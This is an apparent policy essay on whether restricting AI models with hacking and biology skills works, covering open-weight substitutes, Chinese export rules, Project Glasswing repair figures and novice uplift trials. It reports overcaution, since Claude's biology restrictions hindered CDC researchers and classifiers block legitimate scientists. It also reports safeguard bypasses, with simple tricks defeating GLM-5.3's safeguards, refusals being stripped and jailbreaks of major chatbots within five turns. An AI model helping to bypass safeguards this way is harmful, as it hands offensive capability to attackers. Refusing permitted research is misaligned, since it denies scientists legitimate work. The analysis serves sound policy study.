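Open-weight models reached Mythos Preview's level at building exploits well before 2027, at least on one measure. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws and then delayed publishing the weights because of the risk. Anyone could download the weights by the end of September.

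Researchers at Anthropic then ran GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Mythos Preview succeeded in only 14% of attempts, while the leading models in the July test gained full control with about half of the flaws, so the two setups must have differed and their figures should not be combined.

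*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic's researchers also removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals without much damage to its other abilities. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

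Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for years that powerful models need restrictions, so it has an interest in making an unrestricted Chinese model look dangerous. But its finding also means that the restriction on Mythos Preview kept that level of skill from attackers for about five months, which is unflattering for Anthropic to publish. Fasano and colleagues also quote CAISI's September assessment, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

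Moonshot tried to release a strong model without the hacking skill. When it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data and exercises but kept general programming. The company did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It therefore failed twice as many tasks, but it was still better at hacking than Kimi K3, probably because much of the skill comes with being good at programming.

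IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, gives scores on two hacking benchmarks from the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. ExploitGym is the stricter of the two because it counts only complete exploits. Epoch AI estimates that only about 65% of its 898 flaws allow a complete exploit.

| Model | Access | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
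|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open-weight | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 54.4 | 15.0 |

If these figures are comparable with the institutes' figures from July, K3.1 Pro almost matches the leading American models of three or four months earlier on ExploitBench. The comparison is doubtful because the tests differed and the new table includes Moonshot's own internal results. Requests that the closed models blocked also apparently went to a weaker model, so the closed models' scores may be lower than a vetted customer would get.

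Despite Moonshot's restraint, the skill remained available elsewhere. A DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, higher than K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's standard also rises whenever the best model improves, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss.

Anyone can download K3.1 Pro's weights, but IT之家 notes that they take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, which is far too much for a home computer. A criminal would have to rent computers or buy access from a company that hosts the model, and that company could choose to monitor for misuse. Smaller models like GLM-5.3-Flash are easier to run but somewhat less capable.

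The strongest closed models have improved at the long operations where open models were weakest. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on December 1, the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, this network was hardened, and its builders had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

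As of December 2026, an excluded attacker can download a model close to the one Anthropic restricted in April, at least for building exploits. In published tests, no open-weight model comes near what GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, can do in a hardened network.

### Foreign availability and the encryption controls

American export law calls this problem "foreign availability," which exists when foreign buyers can get a comparable item outside the United States in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. The Export Administration Act of 1979 told the Commerce Department to stop requiring licenses for such items when it controlled them for national security reasons, unless the president decided that lifting the control would harm national security. Commerce's regulations still include a procedure for determining foreign availability, which the department used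 in 2015 to find that China already had its own source of a type of etching machine used in chipmaking.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 states that export controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available abroad. Commerce's June order cited the Act's section on emerging technologies, which requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology and whether a control would stop it from spreading. Nobody outside the government knows whether they did so in June.

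An open-weight model easily meets most of the test because anyone can get it and the supply is unlimited, but whether it is comparable is disputed. In June, Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what Amazon had found, but nobody had shown that any foreign model matched Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. The test also excludes American substitutes, so GPT-5.5 would not have counted, although a foreign attacker could buy it as easily as a foreign model.

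The classic case is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market products only with keys of up to 40 bits, while domestic customers could have 128-bit keys. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key is one of about a trillion. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

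Foreigners could get strong encryption despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them strong.

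In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. In his executive order, he declared that exports could harm national security even where comparable products were available abroad, and he exempted encryption from the foreign availability rules. In January 2000, after years of pressure from software companies, the government allowed exports of mass-market encryption of any strength, subject to a technical review.

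The controls did have some effect until then. Most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser, and for years that was the weak export version. This benefited any intelligence agency that wanted to read ordinary traffic, even though anyone who cared could get stronger encryption. But weak encryption also exposed its users to other attackers. In 2015, fifteen years after companies last had a reason to support export-grade keys, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using them.

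The government partly succeeded in restricting encryption because some people did not bother to look for a substitute. A restriction on hacking models targets people who are already looking for tools. It may hold back a bored teenager who would only have tried the most popular chatbot, but a criminal gang will find a substitute such as GLM-5.3.

### China's controls on exporting weights

The supply of substitutes now depends heavily on Chinese companies, and the Chinese government may restrict it. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies had to start registering their exports that day, although the ministries took comments on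 the draft until November 15.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that under the draft, a company would need a license to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of three thresholds: its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it, it has at least two trillion weights, or it ranks among the world's top ten on a recognized measure such as performance or usage. In October, ChinaTalk knew of no Chinese model that met the computing threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had enough weights. None of the four was from Z.ai, so GLM-5.3 would need a license only if it made a top-ten list. There are many such lists, so officials could probably find one that includes it.

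The separate hacking provisions in China's draft export curbs would ban exports of AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code or evading defenses, and require licenses for AI that discovers and exploits flaws, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson cited the risk of attackers using such technology against critical infrastructure. American restrictions target much the same exposure.

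But the draft has large exceptions. It does not cover technology that is already public. OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다* explains that publishing a new open model would count as an export but would get an automatic license on filing. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that both companies had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing within a week of the announcement. The interim rules also did not prevent Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights on November 5.

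If licenses stay automatic, the rules will hardly affect the supply of substitutes. Much depends on whether officials classify a general model that is also good at hacking as an ordinary open release, which would need only a filing, or as hacking AI, which no company could export. Moonshot must have decided to filter K3.1 Pro's training data well before the draft appeared, but the draft gives other Chinese companies a reason to do the same.

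Stricter licensing would make American restrictions more effective, even without an agreement between the two governments. But people would keep the copies of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro they already have, and ChinaTalk points out that the exception for public technology gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final.

Foreigners could also keep using the newest Chinese models as a service, because the draft does not restrict access through an API or a website. The Chinese company running the service would decide whether to monitor them, and the testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards stopped nothing. Companies outside China also publish weights, including OpenAI, whose gpt-oss-120b was the only small model in Fort's test to work out the whole OpenBSD flaw.

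## What is a head start for defenders worth?

A restriction can reduce harm permanently even if attackers get an equally good model a few months later, as long as defenders use those months to repair software. Once everyone who runs a program has installed the repair for a flaw, attackers can't exploit that flaw with any model. The formula for the harm a restriction prevents omits this benefit because it covers only the period before attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models went on general sale or reached criminals.

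Before a flaw is fixed, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then write and release a fix, which protects users only once they install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws much faster, but people still do most of the remaining work.

### An invented example

Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers get one as good, and it finds 1,000 flaws straight away. Maintainers fix 100 a month, so 400 flaws still have no fix when attackers catch up. If users install each fix two months after its release, they also lack the 200 most recent fixes, so attackers can use 600 of the 1,000 flaws.

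The table shows the position when attackers catch up, changing one feature of the example at a time.

| Case | No fix yet | Fix released but not installed | Open to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Head start of three months | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| Head start of twelve months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintainers fix 200 a month | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Users take four months to install | 400 | 400 | 800 |
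| Software updates itself at once | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| The model finds 2,000 flaws | 1,400 | 200 | 1,600 |

The head start prevents most of the exposure even though it leaves 600 flaws open. A flaw-month is one flaw that attackers can use for one month. If attackers had the model from the beginning, they could use all 1,000 flaws for two months and a shrinking number for ten more, a total of 7,000 flaw-months. With the head start, attackers begin with 600 flaws, and the last one closes six months later, a total of 1,800 flaw-months.

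That comparison is a little too favorable to the head start, because once developers release a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. If they do this throughout the head start, the total rises to 2,800 flaw-months, and the head start prevents 60% of the exposure instead of 74%.

The order of repairs can matter more than their number. If 100 of the flaws account for 80% of the potential damage and maintainers fix those first, then after three months users are safe from most of that damage.

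### Who got the stronger tools first

In 2025 policy researchers proposed differential access, a strategy of arranging access to AI hacking tools so that defenders gain more from them than attackers. A developer would promote weak tools widely, check who uses stronger ones, and give the most dangerous only to a few defenders, chosen by how much other people's security depends on them and whether they can use the tools safely. The researchers argued that some defenders should get access even at the strictest level, because attackers may steal a model or use an open one. They also warned that many defenders lack the staff and money to benefit from access alone.

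Project Glasswing began close to the strictest level. On April 7, Anthropic admitted eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

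In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider scheme with three levels and opened all three to applications (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The lowest level covers defensive work such as analyzing malicious software, the middle one adds authorized attacks on a client's systems, and the highest is for organizations that test systems such as power grids and flight systems. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest level.

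Anthropic tested the access levels on 50 simulated attack tasks, using Claude Opus 5.5. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped every task for ordinary customers and 46 of 50 at the lowest level. At the middle level they stopped none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. A stolen account at that level would therefore be as useful for such attacks as the unprotected model.

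OpenAI gave more people access, with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three versions: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview for organizations that protect critical infrastructure. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw. The ordinary model refuses, the version for verified defenders writes the exploit, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also runs it against a live server. OpenAI still blocked verified defenders from using the model to steal passwords or attack other people's systems.

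OpenAI said it did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy. The head start for vetted users therefore came mostly from the model refusing fewer requests, and an attacker with a good jailbreak for GPT-5.5 would have had most of the same advantage. OpenAI's announcement includes praise from Cisco, Intel and other partners but no count of the flaws that vetted users found or fixed, so almost all the public evidence about results comes from Glasswing.

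### How far the repairs got

Anthropic and its partners supplied nearly all of the Glasswing figures. By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. According to October figures in The Hacker News, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software by October. Of all these flaws, more than 33,000 were high or critical. *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, adds that the data came from only 33 organizations and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches.

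That is roughly one patch for every 14 flaws, though the share of flaws repaired may be higher because one patch can repair several. But if each patch had repaired one high or critical flaw, only 28% of those flaws would have had a patch. By then, anyone could already download GLM-5.3, a model about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits.

Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher. About 200 organizations are in the program and 33 supplied data, so Anthropic seems to assume that most of the others found about as much as those 33. Organizations with a lot to report were probably more likely to answer, so the multiplier may be too high.

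The open-source figures show more clearly where the work stalls, because Anthropic's dashboard gives a count for each step. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source findings | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
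| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 97 | 629 |

Confirming the flaws is slow because people do it. Six outside security firms reproduce each problem and write a report for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed about a sixth of the findings and judged 94% of those real. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them. In October it also launched a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* notes that this leaves maintainers to sort the results.

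Maintainers can judge a finding quite differently from the outside firms. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined 34 of Anthropic's published reports on curl, which other AI tools had already searched. The maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed nine. Maintainers of other projects also disagreed with Claude about severity. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* compared findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Maintainers who trusted Claude's ratings would have had trouble knowing which flaws to fix first.

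Fixing flaws is the slowest step on the dashboard. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found, and by May some had asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Between May and November they fixed about 100 flaws a month, the same rate as in the invented example. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to get through the remaining 4,458 reports, although some will turn out not to need a fix.

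The backlog looks worse than it is, because many reports are recent. Developers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it. Garrity's September count implies that maintainers had received only about 2,300 reports by early that month, so more than half of the 5,087 came later. The 629 fixes equal about 27% of those earlier reports. Anthropic also says it misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce.

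Critics doubt even the 629. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, found only 217 fixes in the public ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. The ledger may lag behind the dashboard, since Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only when its disclosure period ends. Garrity has also counted 442 CVEs, the numbered public records of known flaws, that credit Anthropic. Maintainers usually publish a CVE when they have a fix, so 217 is probably too low. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected in June that almost nothing had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. VulnCheck sells competing information about software flaws, but its complaint that the ledger and dashboard don't match is easy to check.

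Installation is the step with the least evidence. Anthropic warns that its count of fixes doesn't show how many people have installed them. One fixed flaw was in wolfSSL, software that billions of devices use to encrypt connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have repaired the code, but each device remains exposed to the flaw until it gets the new version.

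Many operators of industrial equipment are slow to install patches. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank report, cites a survey of 150 operators in which only 15% installed patches at least once a month. About half lacked staff, and about half feared interrupting their operations. IAPS also cites an estimate that the average time between a flaw becoming public and attackers exploiting it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The estimate may overstate the fall, because the 2026 average can't yet include flaws that attackers will first exploit years from now. Even if it does, an operator who patches every three months is too slow.

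The steps go faster when one organization does them all. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and the browser updates itself on most computers. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with the publicly available model Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

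The Claude Security result also supports Epoch AI's warning that a surge in spending may explain much of the rise in discovered flaws. OpenAI was funding similar work at the same time. If money was the main cause, Anthropic's restriction deserves less credit for the repairs. Mozilla's result suggests the model mattered too, because its earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 found less than a tenth as many flaws. But Anthropic doesn't say whether Mozilla put as much time and money into that search.

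It is also unclear what attackers would have done with the flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442, and Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that the fixes came in time. Attackers also ignore most published flaws, so a low figure would be normal with or without a head start.

### The defenders left outside

During the first two months, organizations lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic chose its partners by how many people depended on their software, which left out most organizations that only use software. A small hospital that runs Microsoft's programs still benefits from Microsoft's patches, but nobody in the program was looking for flaws in software the hospital had commissioned for itself.

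Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that high prices and changing access rules keep most small and medium-sized companies from using the strongest models. Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Attackers exploited a software flaw in about a quarter of those incidents, so better passwords and staff training may help most of these companies more than access to Mythos would.

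Foreign defenders' access depended on the US government as well as Anthropic. After the June order, some partners abroad waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic now vets every member of the highest level together with the US government. A foreign grid operator that wants the least restricted version therefore needs approval from American officials, who may consider its country's relations with the United States as well as its need.

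Open-source maintainers had less money and help than the commercial partners. IAPS contrasted the $100 million in credits, mostly for large technology companies, with the $4 million in donations to open-source groups. It also noted that the launch partners did not appear to include the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell. Anthropic let maintainers apply for access through a separate program from the start, and it has since filled some of these gaps. In August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. Independent researchers and individual maintainers can now apply for the lowest level of the October scheme, according to Anthropic's support page. But maintainers also have a burden that other outsiders don't, because they receive the reports whether or not they have the tools to deal with them.

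Other specialists say outsiders lost little because existing tools are good enough. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google's cloud business, told Axios that companies without access to Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their own code and find "a ton of vulnerabilities". Axios also reports that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found only one. VulnCheck has described an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it. AISLE sells a rival product, but the curl and OpenSSL flaws are public.

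If Venables is right, the exclusion did defenders little harm, though the same may be true for attackers, since they can buy the same public models. However, attackers also have to build exploits, where Mythos Preview had its clearest lead, so withholding it should have hurt them more than the excluded defenders. Those defenders still lost time, because its lower rate of false alarms would have sped up one of the steps where their work stalls.

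Anthropic defends its incomplete program by arguing that a few organizations protect a great many people. In June it estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. A fix to an operating system or web browser reaches all its users, even if none of them has a powerful model. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and it describes the worst attack on a partner rather than the harm from a typical flaw. But even if it is several times too high, it supports giving a scarce tool to Microsoft before a thousand small firms.

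### When the delay helps, does nothing or does harm

The delay helps most when defenders can find flaws, write repairs and install them before attackers catch up. Browsers and cloud services are the best candidates, because the company that finds a flaw can also write and deliver the repair. The benefit is permanent only if defenders repair old flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Some Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to check software before they release it, which should slow the arrival of new flaws.

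Planning for a short delay also helps. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. GLM-5.3 caught up in about four months, at least at building exploits.

If a flaw is reported but not fixed, the delay achieves nothing, because attackers who catch up can still exploit it. The same is true if a manufacturer no longer issues patches for old industrial equipment, or if defenders never install the patches available to them. A restriction also gives defenders no real head start if attackers already have a substitute or have got into the restricted program, as a few outsiders did with Mythos Preview.

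A head start can also do harm. If attackers would never have found a flaw, publishing its fix endangers everyone who installs patches slowly. Hurried repairs can also add new flaws, as the software companies 1Password and Veracode have shown with patches written by AI, according to The Hacker News. The program also creates a large store of secret flaws. By November, Anthropic had almost 33,000 findings it had not yet reported to maintainers. It publishes only a coded fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, which lets outsiders check its claims later without learning the details now. But a thief who stole the full list would have thousands of flaws that nobody had started to repair.

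Defenders without access are in the most danger if attackers catch up before the program admits them. Until attackers catch up, they don't have the restricted model either. Afterwards, a company that still can't use it may face criminals with an equally good model that has no safeguards. A developer can avoid this by widening access as soon as a comparable model becomes available to attackers. Anthropic opened its October scheme about a week after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download.

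## Is the answer different for biological misuse?

The formula for the harm a restriction prevents also applies to biology, but with different numbers. A hacker can do everything at a keyboard, while someone planning a biological attack also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, so a model can help with only part of the work. But a successful attack could kill a great many people and nobody could undo it, so even a slight reduction in its probability may be worth a lot.

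Steph Guerra leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American think tank RAND. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process. The attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and can fail at any of these stages.

Measuring how much a model helps is also harder in biology. Testers can let a model attack a simulated company network, but they can't safely ask volunteers to build a biological weapon. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at the testing organization SecureBio, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that detecting a jump in biological ability usually takes slow and costly laboratory experiments. Estimates of the harm an excluded group would cause with a model are therefore even rougher than in cybersecurity.

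### What a delay is worth

Suppose the excluded people have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophic attack with a new model, and a 0.4% chance with the best substitute. As in the earlier invented example, a quarter of them get past the restriction, and the substitute catches up after six months. The restriction lowers the chance of an attack by 0.75 × 0.6% × 0.5, or 0.225 percentage points. If an attack would kill a million people, that saves 2,250 lives on average. Someone who thinks the model adds only a tenth as much danger would estimate 225 lives saved.

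The delay does less lasting good against biological misuse than it does in software. In the invented example of the 1,000 flaws, a six-month head start prevented 60% to 74% of the exposure, because maintainers could repair every flaw within about a year. Medicine is slower. Regulators authorized the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. If defenses against engineered diseases took ten years to build, and the exposure fell steadily to zero over that time, a six-month delay would prevent about 10% of the total exposure and a five-year delay 75%.

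A biological restriction therefore has to last for years to provide most of its benefit, which is difficult if open-weight models match the closed ones within months, as they have in hacking. A short delay still removes some months of danger, but it justifies less disruption to medical research.

Defenders can also try to speed up their own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI gives selected developers and government partners free use of GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, for early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. A model may shorten the search for a vaccine, but the vaccine still has to go through trials and reach people.

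### What developers block

In 2025 developers aimed their biological safeguards at a narrow set of requests. When Anthropic tightened the protections on Claude Opus 4, it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Its tests had shown that that year's models could not meaningfully help a skilled researcher do dangerous work, so the safeguards mainly stopped novices from recreating known weapons. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* reports that OpenAI added protections to GPT-5 although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

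Anthropic was more worried about Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) concludes that the model could give a malicious user abilities "they could not find anywhere else", so Anthropic at first sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Otherwise it would have had to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

The new classifier, introduced in August, rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 can now explain a blood test or teach a biology student, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable 5 for their work.

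These safeguards can fail too. Digital Trends, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Cisco researchers got past the protections of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained potentially dangerous answers. This doesn't show that an attacker could have carried out the instructions.

### Which scientists get more

OpenAI has several programs for biologists who need fewer restrictions. Organizations can apply to use its main models by describing themselves and their planned work (OpenAI, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). Another program is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls (OpenAI, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*). GPT-Rosalind has been available worldwide to eligible organizations since September, according to OpenAI's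 *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had worked with the US government on an access program for the biology abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to Mythos and other Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

Checking institutions should be easier in biology than in cybersecurity, where many skilled people work alone. Dario Amodei told an Anthropic event in June that drug companies already have protocols for handling dangerous material, and that access programs could build on them. But this approach favors established laboratories. A biologist between jobs, or one at a small university that has never dealt with an AI company, may have an equally good reason to use the model and find it much harder to prove.

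Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Partly to avoid such problems, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can still create "high friction" for some researchers.

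The controls also burden scientists in smaller ways. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's classifiers also check the files and search results Claude reads, so a scientist can trigger a block with a document someone else wrote. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before Claude answers. It says this classifier has one of the lowest false alarm rates, but a biologist who triggers a false alarm still pays for the blocked request.

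### Specialized models and their data

Some biological models learn from genetic sequences instead of text. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. These viruses are useful in medicine and do not infect people, but they show that specialized models can design working viruses. Such a model can be fairly small, so a rule like the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered only models trained with enormous computing power, would probably miss it.

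In February 2026, more than 100 researchers proposed in the journal *Science* to control the data these models learn from, as Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports. They want governments to limit access to a narrow band of new and sensitive data about pathogens and leave most biological data open. Privacy rules already work this way for health records, which qualified researchers can use under supervision. The group also asked governments to make sure that scientists in poorer institutions and countries don't lose out.

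Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers, said some developers already leave virology data out of training. But if the data stay public, somebody else can add them to a downloaded model. Pannu also said experts have not agreed on a framework for deciding which datasets are dangerous. Limiting access to new data would not remove the copies people have already downloaded, so its effect would grow slowly as the old data became less useful.

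### What novices achieved with a model

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working on five tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks together modeled the production of a virus, using a harmless kind that doctors use in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet along with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

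Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). Model users did better at growing human cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55% of the others, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. They also succeeded about six days earlier on average. More model users than others reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

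The trial could have missed a real difference between the groups. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish, but so few people did that Hong and colleagues calculate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with models slightly hindering novices or more than doubling their success.

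Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which made the tasks easier than they would be for a real attacker. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if people learn manual work best by watching it.

Models helped much more on written and computer tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of hard biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models over two months. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, typically did one programming task each, either with or without models. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95%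 interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four sets that experts tried.

The comparison with experts probably favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written results also depend on just ten people. But the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that a practiced user would have gained more. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

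### Newer models and substitutes

Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a newer Anthropic test of biological data analysis. Claude Mythos Preview answered 83% of the questions that at least one human expert had solved, and 30% of the 23 that no expert had. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 37% and 5%. When Mythos Preview solved one of the hardest questions, it usually did so in one or two of five attempts, so luck played some part. The results show much better analysis, but the test involved no laboratory work.

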